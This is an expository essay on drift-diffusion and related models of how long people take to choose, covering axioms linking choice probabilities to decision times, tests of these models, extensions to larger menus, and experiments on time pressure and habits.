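Suppose a person chooses an apple over a banana 75% of the time and the banana over a carrot 75% of the time, and takes 1 second over each pair. The odds are 3 to 1 in both pairs, so the product rule requires odds of 9 to 1 for the apple over the carrot, or 90%. Under invariance, decision time is proportional to accuracy divided by log-odds. For the apple and the carrot, accuracy is 1.6 times as high as for the other pairs (0.4 instead of 0.25) and the log-odds are twice as high (2.20 instead of 1.10), so the predicted time is 1.6/2 = 0.8 seconds. If the measured time is clearly different, no DDM with a single threshold fits.

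If it does fit, the threshold is √(1.10/0.5) = 1.48. The apple's utility exceeds the banana's by 1.10/1.48 = 0.74 and the carrot's by twice that, 1.48. We could not find these numbers from the choices alone, because the log-odds give only the product of the threshold and the utility difference. Someone with the same choice probabilities who took 4 seconds to choose between the apple and the banana would have twice the threshold and half the utility difference.

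The times in these formulas must exclude non-decision time. If seeing the fruit and reaching for it takes half a second, the measured times are 1.5 and 1.3 seconds. Invariance applied to the measured times would require 1.2 seconds for the apple and the carrot, so an experimenter who forgot to subtract the half second would wrongly reject the model.

Real data never satisfy such equations exactly, and Baldassi and colleagues also work out how much small violations matter. If the person chooses the apple over the carrot only 85% of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 1.73, while the log-odds of the two 75% pairs add up to 2.20, so the product rule fails by 0.46. The theorem guarantees a DDM whose choice probabilities are all within a quarter of this violation, or about 12 percentage points. The actual fit is closer, since averaging the log-odds gives probabilities of 72%, 72% and 87%,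 all within 3 points of the data. When invariance fails, a similar bound holds for decision times.

### One ordering, and no link between time and choice

In the DDM, decision times track choice probabilities exactly when they track utility differences. Baldassi and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that, of any two pairs of options, the pair with the smaller utility difference has both the higher error rate and the longer average decision time, where an error is choosing the lower-utility option. At every moment, the person is also more likely to be still undecided about that pair. Gustav Fechner measured the difference between sensations by how often people confused them, and James McKeen Cattell by how long people took to tell them apart. If people follow the DDM, the two methods always rank the differences in the same order.

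Proposition 3 shows that, for any given pair, the time a choice takes is statistically independent of which option the person chooses. If someone chooses the apple over the banana 75% of the time, they do so in 75% of their quickest choices and 75% of their slowest. This is because every path of evidence that ends with the apple has a mirror image that ends with the banana at the same moment, and the path to the apple is always three times as likely. Choosing the banana therefore takes as long on average as choosing the apple, whereas Luce's formula for single responses implies that the rarer choice takes longer.

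Both propositions require thresholds that are equally far from the starting point. Suppose the person already has the banana and can swap it for the apple. In the units of the earlier example, swapping requires net evidence of 2 in favour of the apple, but keeping the banana requires only 1 in favour of the banana. If the two fruits have equal utility, the person swaps a third of the time. Swapping takes 1.33 seconds on average and keeping the banana takes 0.83, so time and choice are no longer independent. A path that ends at 2 has a mirror image that reaches −1 earlier, so the two paths no longer end at the same moment.

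Proposition 2 also fails. If the apple is better by 0.48, the person swaps half the time and takes 1.04 seconds. If it is worse by 0.48, the person swaps 19% of the time and takes 0.89 seconds. The utility difference is the same size in both cases, but the error rates and times differ.

The product rule still holds in a modified form. In *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the option a person already has and the one on offer, and state the rule for the probability that the offered option displaces the current one. In the example, the apple's utility is 0.48 higher than the banana's. The apple displaces the banana 50% of the time, and the banana displaces the apple 19% of the time. The ratio is 2.6, and its logarithm is the threshold for swapping times the utility difference, 2 × 0.48. So an experimenter can still recover the relative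 sizes of utility differences, provided each option is sometimes the one the person already has.

### What averages leave out

Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*, object that Baldassi and colleagues' conditions are necessary for the DDM but not sufficient. This is compatible with the theorem's "if and only if", because the theorem characterises only the choice frequencies and average times that a DDM can produce. A person could match all of these and still not follow a DDM, because their times might have the wrong distribution or be related to their choices. For example, someone who always took exactly 1 second over the apple and the banana, and exactly 0.8 seconds over the apple and the carrot, would satisfy all three axioms. Baldassi and colleagues partly accept this. They describe the DDM that their formulas recover as the only candidate, and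 suggest comparing its predicted distribution of times with the observed one. That comparison would detect the person who always takes exactly 1 second, but it would not show whether quick choices differ from slow ones.

Fudenberg and colleagues' own test uses the full joint distribution of choices and times for one pair. It also lets the threshold change as time passes, so that a person might require a lot of evidence at the start and less later on. Let p(*t*) be the probability that the person chooses the more popular option, given that they decide at time *t*. The imbalance of choices at time *t* is

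I(*t*) = (2p(*t*) − 1) × log(p(*t*)/(1 − p(*t*))),

which is zero for an even split and grows as one option dominates. They then define

revealed drift = √(average imbalance/(2 × average decision time)),

revealed boundary at time *t* = log(p(*t*)/(1 − p(*t*)))/(2 × revealed drift).

"Boundary" here means the threshold. These formulas set the total noise in the net evidence to 1, whereas Baldassi and colleagues' version sets it to √2, so the same person's drift and boundary are smaller here by a factor of √2. If choices between the apple and the banana are 75/25 at every moment, the average imbalance is 0.55, the revealed drift is 0.52 and the revealed boundary is 1.05.

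If the revealed drift is not zero, some DDM fits the data exactly when the observed distribution of decision times is the one that the revealed drift and boundary would produce. The choices put no restriction on the model, because the boundary can always vary over time to match p(*t*), so only the decision times can test it. With several pairs, the boundary must also be the same for every pair, and the revealed drifts must add up. They do in the fruit example, where the drifts of 0.52 for the apple over the banana and 0.52 for the banana over the carrot sum to the 1.05 for the apple over the carrot, apart from rounding.

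Using only averages can also distort the estimate of preference. Suppose the person still chooses the apple 75% of the time in 1 second on average, but chooses it in about 90% of the quicker half of choices and only about 60% of the slower half. The average imbalance is then 0.92 instead of 0.55, and the revealed drift is 0.68 instead of 0.52. The revealed boundary falls from about 1.6 in the quick choices to 0.3 in the slow ones. Baldassi and colleagues' formulas would give this person the same utility difference as someone whose choices were equally consistent at all speeds, understating it by nearly a quarter. The error is always an underestimate because imbalance rises increasingly steeply as choices become more one-sided, so variation over time raises its average.

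To apply the test to a finite sample, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate p(*t*) with a flexible regression, calculate the revealed drift and boundary, and simulate many decision times from them. They then compare how many simulated and observed times fall into each of several intervals. They tried this on 500 artificial data sets from each model, each with 1,000 choices from one pair. One model had exponentially distributed times, equivalent to the race in which each option can finish at any moment. They gave it the same choice probability and average time as a DDM, so no test based on averages could tell the two apart. The table shows how often the test rejected the DDM at the 5% significance level.

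| How the data arose | Test assumes a constant threshold | Test allows a threshold whose slope changes twice |
|---|---|---|
| DDM with a constant threshold | 5% | 11% |
| DDM with a falling threshold | 100% | 9% |
| Exponential race | 100% | 28% |

Fudenberg and colleagues consider the test good at detecting the exponential race, and it is if the experimenter assumes a simple threshold. But then the test also rejects the DDM for people who follow it with a falling threshold. With the flexible threshold, the test failed to reject the exponential race in more than two thirds of the data sets where it should have. Most experiments collect far fewer than a thousand choices from the same pair by the same person, so for now the theorem seems to us more useful for interpreting the DDM than for refuting it.

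The method also cannot recover the threshold when the revealed drift is zero, because a person with no preference splits their choices evenly at every moment whatever the threshold is. Recovering it from the decision times alone was an unsolved mathematical problem when the article appeared. A fixed non-decision time is no problem for the theorem, since we can treat the threshold as infinite until that time has passed. If non-decision time varies from choice to choice, Fudenberg and colleagues suspect that nobody can identify it separately without further assumptions about the threshold.

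### When should a person settle for less evidence?

In many experiments, slow choices are less accurate than quick ones, which a constant threshold cannot explain. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove that, for a given pair, accuracy falls with decision time if and only if the threshold does. The mirror images show why, because they imply that the log-odds of a correct choice at time *t* are proportional to the threshold at that time. If the threshold is 5/(1 + *t*) after *t* seconds and the utility difference is 0.5 in Baldassi and colleagues' units, the person is right 78% of the time when deciding after 1 second, 62% after 4 seconds and 56% after 9.

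Slower choices can be less accurate even though they rest on more evidence. If an experimenter forced people to stop at a fixed time, later choices would be more accurate. But people who choose when to stop will stop early when the evidence happens to be strong, so the slow choices are the ones in which it stayed weak. With a constant threshold, this selection effect exactly cancels the benefit of more evidence.

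Whether a falling threshold is sensible depends on what the person knows at the start. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, each unit of time spent deliberating has a constant cost *c*, and the person chooses the option with the higher estimated utility. Suppose the person knows that one option is better by exactly 1 but not which one. If the evidence is evenly balanced after ten seconds, noise must have hidden the difference. The person knows no more about which option is better than at the start and should require as much evidence as before, so a constant threshold is best. Abraham Wald and others established this result in the 1940s.

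In ordinary choices people rarely know how much better one option is. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore assume that the person begins with normally distributed beliefs about each option's utility, with variance σ₀². If the evidence is still balanced after ten seconds, the options are probably about equally good. Further thought would take time and gain very little, so the person should stop and choose.

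The person should stop when the estimated utility difference exceeds a limit that falls steadily towards zero. The threshold for accumulated evidence also shrinks to zero in the end, but it may rise first. This is because the person estimates the utility difference by dividing the net evidence by (α²/σ₀² + *t*), where α is the noise in the evidence about each option. As time passes, the same estimate requires more evidence, and at first this can outweigh the falling limit. After a long time, the threshold for evidence is close to

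1/(2*c* × (1/σ₀² + *t*/α²)).

A higher cost of time lowers the threshold at every moment. More initial uncertainty raises it, so Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to deliberate longer when choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same utility difference.

Accuracy need not fall steadily with decision time for every pair, since the threshold can rise at first. But average accuracy across pairs never rises with decision time if the person's initial beliefs match the range of pairs they face. In the pooled data, quick choices tend to come from easy pairs, which adds to the selection effect within each pair. This makes accuracy fall with decision time even when the threshold is constant, so slow errors in such data are not evidence of a falling threshold.

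Finding that someone's threshold falls would not prove that they deliberate optimally either. Fudenberg and colleagues show that practically any threshold is optimal for some cost of time that varies during the decision. Their theory adds an explanation of why the threshold should fall when the cost is constant.

### Do people's thresholds fall?

Fudenberg and colleagues fitted their model to an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel. The experimenters asked 39 people not to eat for three hours, had them rate 70 foods from −10 to 10, and then gave each person 100 choices between two foods. A falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one for all but 3 people. An approximation to the optimal threshold also fitted better than an exponentially falling one for 30 of the 39.

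The raw times are less clear. Only 12 people took significantly different average times to choose the higher-rated and lower-rated foods, though all 12 chose the higher-rated food faster. The fitted thresholds also depend on treating differences in ratings as differences in utility. Two pairs with the same difference in ratings may differ in difficulty, and mixing them would make slow choices less accurate even if the threshold never moved. So we doubt that the result for 36 of 39 people is as strong as it looks.

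Bhui (2019) avoided this problem with a task in which the experimenter knows the value of each option. People watched moving dots and judged whether more were going left or right, and their pay depended on how many dots moved in the direction they chose. Falling thresholds fitted most participants better than a constant threshold. The constant threshold matched their average times and accuracy well, but only falling thresholds correctly predicted how few very slow choices they made.

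Other evidence favours constant thresholds. *Time-varying decision boundaries* describes one reanalysis, of eight studies, that favoured them overall, and another in which five of six experiments did. This may be because, by the article's calculations, optimal thresholds fall noticeably only under limited conditions, and only when some decisions are extremely difficult. Slow errors can also have other causes, such as a drift that varies from one occasion to the next. Some people make fast errors instead, and Echenique and colleagues note that psychologists account for these by letting the starting point of the evidence vary.

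Decision times can track choice probabilities even if thresholds fall. If a person's threshold falls in the same way for every pair, a larger utility difference still brings the net evidence to the threshold sooner. The threshold is higher at that earlier moment, so the choices are also more consistent. Pairs closer to 50/50 still take longer, and pairs with equal choice probabilities still take equally long. But the formula relating decision time to choice probability changes, so invariance fails. A person can therefore violate Baldassi and colleagues' axioms even though their average decision time is an exact function of their choice probabilities.

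## Extending the drift-diffusion model to three or more options

The DDM predicts how long a person takes to choose between two options, and Rommeswinkel's conditions rank menus of every size. The two can be combined, with the DDM supplying the times for pairs and the conditions extending those times to larger menus. Rommeswinkel shows that this combination leaves very little freedom, and that the resulting formula is hard to explain by any process of gathering evidence. Each of the models that psychologists and economists use for three or more options avoids this formula by breaking one of the conditions.

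### From a line to a plane

In the DDM, one number describes the state of the evidence, because anything that favours the apple counts equally against the banana. The person chooses the apple when this number reaches one end of an interval, and the banana when it reaches the other. If we add a carrot, there are three leads: apple over banana, banana over carrot, and apple over carrot. The first two add up to the third, so we need two numbers, and the evidence moves around a plane instead of along a line. The person decides when it crosses some boundary in the plane, but the DDM does not specify what shape that boundary should have.

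Suppose the evidence so far adds up to 10 for the apple, 9 for the banana and 2 for the carrot. The apple leads the runner-up by 1 and the average of its rivals by 4.5. If the totals were 10, 5.5 and 5.5, both leads would be 4.5. Someone who requires a lead of 4 over the average would stop in both cases, while someone who requires a lead of 4 over the runner-up would stop only in the second. With two options, the runner-up is the only rival, so the two rules are identical and no experiment on pairs can show which one a person follows.

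Heathcote and Matzke (2022) describe evidence accumulation as a race in which each runner finishes when it has gathered a threshold amount of evidence. They treat the two-option drift-diffusion model as a special case in which the runners interact. With two runners, the simplest interaction is that each gains the evidence the other loses. With three, one runner's gain could come equally from both rivals or mostly from the stronger one.

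Deriving the optimal policy doesn't produce a simple rule either. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, treated choice as deciding what to look at next, and had to approximate the optimal policy. The resulting policy is to look at options whose estimated values are both high and uncertain. It gives a reasonable account of where people look and what they choose, with both two and three options.

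Diederich's *Comparing the 2N-ary Choice Tree model and the Cube model* compares two new models of how people pick the best and the worst of three options. The 2N-ary Choice Tree model is a random walk on a tree that keeps two counters for every option.

### From pairs to menus of three

Rommeswinkel's argument assumes that choices satisfy IIA and that average decision times satisfy independence and continuity over a rich supply of options. Together with positivity, these premises imply that decision times rank menus by an entropy of their choice probabilities, so two menus with the same entropy take equally long, even if one has two options and the other has three. The argument also assumes that the times for pairs are those of a DDM with one threshold.

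This is enough to calculate the time for many menus of three. We find the pair that has the same entropy as the menu and apply the DDM formula to that pair. If μ is the smaller probability in the pair and *r* is 1, the steps are

entropy of the menu → μ with H(μ) = that entropy → time = *k* × (1 − 2μ)/(log(1 − μ) − log μ),

where H(μ) is the Shannon entropy of a pair with probabilities μ and 1 − μ, and *k* is the square of the threshold in units of the noise. All these times exclude non-decision time.

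The 80/10/10 menu, for example, has the same entropy as a pair split about 66/34. The DDM time for that pair is 96% of the time for a 50/50 pair, so the time for the three-option menu must also be 96% of the 50/50 time. The table gives the results for other menus.

| Menu of three | Entropy (bits) | Pair with the same entropy | Time, relative to a 50/50 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.16 | 97.6/2.4 | 0.51 |
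| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.57 | 87/13 | 0.78 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.92 | 66/34 | 0.96 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.37 | none | more than 1 |
| three equal options | 1.58 | none | more than 1 |

No pair has more than 1 bit of entropy, so we can infer from pairs only that the last two menus take longer than any pair. When the two less popular of three options are equally likely, a pair with the same entropy exists only if the favourite gets at least about 77% of the choices. Above 1 bit, the time can follow any continuous, increasing curve. If it kept rising at its rate at 1 bit, three equal options would take about 27% longer than two, but the argument doesn't require this.

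The results also depend on *r*. With *r* = 2, choosing from the 80/10/10 menu would take 88% as long as choosing from a 50/50 pair, instead of 96%.

The transformation's middle step is awkward. For a pair of options, working back from the entropy recovers the probability of the less popular one. For the 80/10/10 menu, it gives 34%, which is not the probability of any option on the menu. It is hard to imagine a way of choosing among these three options that would take exactly as long as comparing two other options chosen 66% and 34% of the time.

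Running one DDM after another is a more natural approach, but the total time then depends on the order of the decisions. Suppose the traveller who drives 60% of the time, and otherwise flies or takes the bus equally often, first decides whether to drive. Measured in units of the time for a 50/50 pair, this 60/40 decision takes 0.99. The traveller needs the second decision, between airplane and bus, 40% of the time, so the total is 1.39. If the traveller instead first decides whether to fly, the 20/80 decision takes 0.87. The 25/75 decision between bus and car takes 0.91 and is needed 80% of the time, so the total is 1.59. The second order takes 15% longer, although the choice probabilities are the same. The order would never matter if the time for a pair were proportional to its Shannon entropy, but the DDM's time isn't.

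### An impossibility or a restriction?

Rommeswinkel lists three ways to extend the DDM to three or more options. The first is to drop the requirement that decision times increase continuously with the times of sub-decisions, which means giving up independence or continuity. The second is to drop IIA. The third is to keep all the conditions, accept the transformation, and look for a random process and a stopping rule that would produce it.

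A fourth solution is to give up exact agreement with the DDM on pairs and use Luce's process of discarding options. If discards take no fixed time, its average times follow Shannon entropy and satisfy every condition on menus. On pairs, its times are hard to tell apart from the DDM's unless one option is chosen far more often than the other. Someone who trusts the conditions more than the exact DDM formula could reasonably prefer this solution.

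Rommeswinkel writes that the theorem "can also be understood as an impossibility result". That seems too strong for this application. The transformation is continuous and increasing, so a person could have exactly these choice probabilities and average times. The argument restricts what the times can be but leaves open whether any plausible process generates them. That open question is still a serious problem for the DDM as an explanation, because the model appeals mainly by deriving both the choice and the time from one simple process.

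Giving up IIA may also be less of a drawback than it seems, because a modeller who wants to explain similarity and compromise effects has to abandon it anyway. Rommeswinkel mentions these effects as a separate reason why extending the DDM is difficult. The trade-off matters most for menus without these effects.

### Races and competing accumulators

Most extensions give every option its own accumulator and let them all gather evidence at once. They differ in how the accumulators affect one another. Teodorescu and Usher (2014), in *Disentangling Decision Models*, compared five designs in three studies that combined simulations with experiments:

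- In an independent race, the accumulators ignore one another and the first to reach a threshold wins.
- In a normalised race, each option's input is scaled by the total input from the menu.
- With feed-forward inhibition, evidence for one option counts against the others as it arrives.
- In max-minus-next diffusion, the person stops when the leader is far enough ahead of the runner-up.
- In leaky competing accumulators, each total decays over time and suppresses the others as it grows.

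Teodorescu and Usher point out that most such models can account for existing data, even though some assume that the options compete and others don't. All five predict a decision time, because in each the evidence determines when the person stops.

In an independent race with a fixed threshold, such as the exponential race, adding an option can only make decisions faster. Raising the threshold with the number of options, as in the model of Usher, Olami and McClelland, avoids this but makes decision time a discontinuous function of the choice probabilities. A third option that the person chooses once in a thousand times raises the threshold as much as an attractive one would, so the decision time does not return to its value for the pair as the third option's probability falls to zero.

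Max-minus-next diffusion is the model closest to the DDM, since it becomes the DDM when only two options remain. It violates IIA, which we can see by extending the example of the apple and the banana. Suppose half of the pieces of evidence favour the apple, a quarter the banana and a quarter the carrot, and the person stops when the leader is two pieces ahead of the runner-up. With only the apple and the banana, two thirds of the pieces favour the apple. The person then chooses the apple four times as often as the banana, or 80% of the time, after 3.6 pieces on average.

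With all three options, the person chooses the apple about 70% of the time and the others about 15% each, after 5.3 pieces on average. Under IIA, the odds of apple against banana would stay at 4 to 1, which would give 67% for the apple and 17% for each of the others. Instead, the odds rise to about 4.6 to 1.

With the carrot present, the apple can beat the banana by more than two pieces. For example, the sequence apple, carrot, apple, apple puts the apple two pieces ahead of the carrot but three ahead of the banana. This sequence is 2³ = 8 times as likely as the one we get by swapping the apple and the banana throughout, in which the banana wins. With only the apple and the banana, this ratio is always 2² = 4, so adding the carrot must raise the average over all sequences above 4. If the threshold stays the same, adding a third option therefore increases the better option's advantage over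 the worse one.

### Looking at three snacks

Another well-known extension adds attention. *Multialternative drift diffusion model predicts the relationship between visual fixations and choice* (Krajbich and Rangel, 2011) starts from the finding that people tend to choose the options they look at longer. In its model, evidence for an option grows faster while the person is looking at it, and the max-minus-next rule determines when the person chooses.

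An eye-tracking study of choices among three items tested the model. The model gave a quantitatively accurate description of how choices, decision times and gaze were related, with its main parameter values taken from earlier work on choices between two items. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit with new parameters would be, because a model with enough free parameters can often describe three-option data after the fact.

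The model violates IIA for the same reason max-minus-next diffusion does. It also differs from the DDM on pairs, because the speed at which evidence grows depends on where the person is looking. A pair's average decision time therefore depends on more than its choice probabilities. Given these differences, the model's success with three items supports the idea of comparing the leader with the runner-up, but it doesn't show whether a model that satisfied Rommeswinkel's conditions would have done worse.

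The role of attention is also less certain than it was in 2011. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) examines the possibility that people look at an option after they have already decided on it. To the extent that this happens, looking results from the choice, and a model in which looking always speeds up evidence accumulation overstates its influence. The measured decision time would also include some time after the decision.

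### Comparing two options at a time

Limits on working memory make it doubtful that people can gather evidence about every option at once. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2022), in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*, propose a procedure that needs only comparisons of pairs. It is called the Metropolis-DDM, after a method that physicists introduced in 1953 for exploring large sets of possibilities at random. The person

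1. starts with an arbitrary option, the incumbent;
2. picks another option at random, the proposal;
3. compares the two with a DDM and keeps the winner as the new incumbent;
4. repeats the last two steps until time runs out, then chooses the incumbent.

If comparisons were instant and always correct, it would be better to discard each losing option for good, because finding the best of n options would then take only n − 1 comparisons. When comparisons are noisy, the losing option may be the better one, so the procedure allows it to be compared again.

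Suppose the traveller is equally likely to start with any option, each proposal is equally likely, and the car beats either alternative in 75% of comparisons. The car is the incumbent a third of the time at the start, 50% of the time after one comparison, 56% after two and 59% after three. This share approaches 60%, the probability under Luce's rule. The procedure thus satisfies IIA in the long run but not after a few comparisons. After one comparison, the car is only twice as likely as the airplane, although it would be three times as likely if those were the only options.

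Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' version takes as given a deadline *t*, set externally by, for example, an experimenter or a closing market, and predicts the choice probabilities. In the simplest case these follow Luce's rule, with the weight of option *a* equal to exp(*u(a)*/λ(*t*)). Here *u* is utility, and λ(*t*) is the amount of noise when the person has time *t* (earlier, λ denoted the threshold). The noise normally falls as the deadline gets longer. If a longer deadline halves it, the odds of car against airplane rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the traveller's choice probabilities change from 20/20/60 percent to about 9/9/82 percent.

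People who decide for themselves when to stop take longer over menus from which they choose more evenly, but when someone else sets the time, a longer time makes choices from the same menu less even. In the example, the entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.87 bits as the deadline lengthens. An experimenter who pooled data from different deadlines could therefore find that slower choices are less evenly spread, even if both relationships hold perfectly.

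### When a pairwise procedure predicts a time

*Algorithmic Decision Processes* generalises the procedure to predict decision times as well. Baldassi and colleagues replace the deadline with a random number of comparisons that doesn't depend on the comparisons' outcomes. For example, the person might continue with a fixed probability after each comparison. The average decision time is then the sum of the comparisons' average durations, each multiplied by the probability that the person gets that far. Baldassi and colleagues derive explicit formulas for the choice probabilities and the average time. The comparisons can follow almost any two-option model, including a DDM that favours the incumbent.

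Suppose the person makes the same number of comparisons on average, whatever the menu. The predicted time is then the same for three equally good options as for two, because every comparison is 50/50 in both menus. This contradicts the idea that decision time rises with the entropy of the choice probabilities, since any entropy is higher for three equally likely options than for two.

Independence fails too. Suppose the apple and a date each have a weight of 2, and the banana and the carrot each have a weight of 1. Choosing between the banana and the carrot takes some time, whereas a date on its own requires no comparison. If we add the apple to both menus, the person chooses it half the time in each, after enough comparisons. Independence therefore requires choosing among the apple, banana and carrot to take longer than choosing between the apple and the date. But some comparisons in the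 larger menu are between fruits with unequal weights, which are quicker, so choosing from that menu takes only 97% as long. This procedure therefore takes the first way out, but in a way that few people would find realistic.

We could repair the prediction by assuming that people make more comparisons when the menu is larger or its options are closer. With the right number for each menu, the times could even follow Rommeswinkel's transformation. However, the prediction would then depend entirely on the number of comparisons, which the model does not explain. Baldassi and colleagues leave that explanation to future research and analyse one fixed menu at a time. Their formulas are useful for fitting data from a given menu, but they do not yet predict how decision times change from one menu to another.

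With a strict deadline, the average decision time equals the deadline, whatever the options are. The choice probabilities also shift slightly towards options that are harder to compare, because the deadline is more likely to fall during a long comparison than a short one. Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2020), in *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes*, conjectured that, as the deadline gets longer, each option's chance of being the incumbent becomes proportional to its Luce weight multiplied by the average length of the comparisons in which it is the incumbent. Simulations supported the conjecture, and *Algorithmic Decision Processes* contains a proof. The traveller's comparisons are quickest when the car is the incumbent, so the car is chosen 58.8% of the time instead of 60%. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid nearly all of this bias by assuming that people propose slow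 comparisons less often.

### Decision times in menus of up to 36 snacks

Few experiments have measured how decision times for preferences grow with the number of options. In Thomas and colleagues' experiment, decision times rose by 85 milliseconds per snack, or about 2.3 seconds between menus of 9 and 36 snacks. The share of snacks that people looked at fell by around 40 percentage points over the same range. People chose one of the highest-rated snacks they had seen 84% of the time, and this rate hardly changed with the size of the menu.

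These findings count against the pairwise procedure with a fixed number of comparisons, because people take longer over larger menus. They also count against the idea that people stop at the first snack that is good enough. If they did, they would choose the last snack they looked at unless they had looked at them all, but they did this only 44% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues compared two models of choices among snacks, one in which independent accumulators race and one in which the accumulators gather evidence relative to one another. In the versions considered here, looking at a snack could increase its value. The relative model accurately reproduced people's average decision times, while the independent race predicted times that were too short for fast people and too long for slow ones. A third model, in which the chance of stopping rises over time, matched the average times about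 as well as the relative model.

This supports competition between options, but it is only a weak test of how decision time depends on menu size. Thomas and colleagues fitted the models separately for each menu size, so each model could use a different threshold for 9 snacks than for 36. A model can then match the times for both menus without explaining why they differ. Krajbich and Rangel's test is better in this respect because they used parameters from choices between pairs, although it covers only the step from two options to three.

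Neither experiment compares menus that would show which process people use to choose among three options. To find out, an experimenter could time a person on many pairs and then on a menu with choice probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. With *r* = 1, the transformation predicts a deliberation time 4% shorter than for a 50/50 pair. If the person instead uses one DDM to decide whether to take the favourite, and a second to choose between the other two if they reject it, the time should be 7% longer than for the 50/50 pair. If deliberation times for that pair have a mean and standard deviation of one second, the experimenter would need about 1,500 repetitions of each menu to distinguish these predictions reliably. People would probably remember their earlier answers long before that, so the experimenter would need many different menus with nearly the same choice probabilities.

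## What moves decision times when choice probabilities stay the same

Rommeswinkel's conditions and the single-threshold DDM both imply sufficiency, meaning that decisions from menus with the same choice probabilities take the same time. But sufficiency can easily fail in the DDM when the threshold varies. If a person's threshold doubles while the utility difference halves, the choice probabilities stay the same, but the average time is four times as long, because the person needs twice as much evidence and gathers it half as fast.

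Differences in caution (the height of the threshold) can also reverse the order of menus by decision time. Suppose one person takes 1 second, excluding non-decision time, to choose from an even pair. Someone with twice the threshold takes 4 seconds over an even pair and 2.9 seconds over a 90/10 pair. If we compared the first person's time on the even pair with the second person's time on the 90/10 pair, we would wrongly conclude that the 90/10 choice was the closer one. Times are comparable across people or tasks only if caution is the same.

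People seem to allow for a chooser's caution when they infer preferences from decision times. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, found that participants inferred a stronger preference from a quicker choice and took into account whether the chooser was feeling cautious or careless.

### Time pressure

Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, used instructions to change how cautious people were. Eight Caltech students rated 50 snacks and then made about 750 choices between pairs of them in each of two sessions. The pictures appeared for 20 milliseconds, and the students chose by looking towards one side of the screen. The instructions were to answer only once they were sure in one session, and as quickly as possible in the other.

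Under pressure, the average decision time fell from 574 to 426 milliseconds, and the students chose the higher-rated snack 75.7% of the time instead of 83.2%. In the fitted DDM, the threshold fell by about 40%. How strongly a difference in ratings affected the drift hardly changed, although the drift may have varied more from one choice to the next.

This alone does not violate sufficiency, because the choice probabilities changed too. But even the easiest pairs without pressure took longer on average (517 milliseconds) than the hardest pairs with it (433 milliseconds). In both sessions the students were more accurate when the ratings were further apart, so an easy pair under pressure probably had about the same choice probabilities as a harder pair without it, even though the harder pair took longer.

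The sample was only eight students, and two of them were both faster and more accurate under pressure, though one was only slightly more accurate. The effect of time limits also appears outside the laboratory. In the chess games analysed in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), players with more time remaining took longer over their moves, and their moves were better for any given time spent.

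The obvious remedy is to compare menus only within one person and under the same instructions. Presenting the menus in random order also helps, because the person then cannot set a different threshold for each menu in advance. According to *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), people may use a single threshold that falls over time when hard and easy trials are mixed without any cue. A single threshold would be enough for sufficiency, as long as it falls in the same way for every pair.

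### Time spent seeing and moving

In the fitted models, non-decision time made up about two thirds of the students' measured time without pressure and more than four fifths with it. Pressure therefore shortened the measured time by only a quarter but shortened the deliberation by about 60%, from 195 to 76 milliseconds.

Non-decision time can also account for most of the difference in response times between two people. Without pressure, two of the students had almost the same accuracy, 85.3% and 85.7%, but took 681 and 480 milliseconds respectively. In the model, non-decision time accounts for 162 of the 201 milliseconds between them. On this estimate, the slower student mostly took longer to see the picture and move their eyes, and was not much more cautious.

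Comparing a person only with themselves does not always solve this problem. Another student was right about 76% of the time in both sessions but took 436 milliseconds without pressure and 343 with it. According to the model, a change in non-decision time accounts for 71 milliseconds of this 93-millisecond difference, so an experimenter who assumed that pressure affects only the threshold would misread the result.

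Non-decision time violates sufficiency only if it differs between menus, for example because some take longer to read. Experimenters can reduce this problem by showing all options in the same format. They can also time people on the same displays with one option already marked as the answer, and subtract those times from the response times. Estimating non-decision time from the choices is less reliable, because it depends on the rest of the model being right.

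### Habits and head starts

A person may start with net evidence closer to one threshold than to the other. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* suggests that when a person repeatedly chooses an option, the habit moves the starting point towards that option's threshold. An option's position on the screen can have a similar effect. Five of the eight Caltech students either chose one side more often or chose it faster.

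Suppose the traveller is choosing between car and airplane, and the thresholds are 2 and −2 in the units used earlier. The traveller might drive 75% of the time because they like the car more. A traveller who likes both equally, but starts with net evidence of 1 for the car out of habit, also drives 75% of the time.

| | The car is better, no habit | Equally good, habit of driving |
|---|---|---|
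| Share of trips by car | 75% | 75% |
| Average time | 1.82 s | 1.50 s |
| Average time when choosing the car | 1.82 s | 1.17 s |
| Average time when choosing the airplane | 1.82 s | 2.50 s |

Sufficiency fails because average times differ even when the choice probabilities are the same. Choice probabilities can also fail to order menus by decision time. If the airplane is better by just enough to offset the habit, the traveller's choices split 50/50 and take 1.64 seconds, less than the 1.82 seconds for a 75/25 choice without a habit.

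A head start matters less as evidence accumulates, so its influence should fade in slow choices. In two studies reported in *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, people were somewhat more likely to choose the item they saw first, and this advantage was smaller in slower choices. The pattern fits a head start, but it may instead have arisen because people who decided quickly spent a larger share of their time looking at the first item.

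If a bias attaches to a position or a default, the experimenter can detect it by swapping the options, because a preference follows the option while the bias stays with the position or default. A habit of taking the car is harder to isolate. The experimenter can fit a model with an adjustable starting point, but a bias may also act on the drift, as *Multiphasic value biases in fast-paced decisions* describes. Sufficiency would still hold if the bias in the drift were constant, but we would mistake the habit for a preference because such a bias is indistinguishable from a utility difference.

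### Two good options or two bad ones

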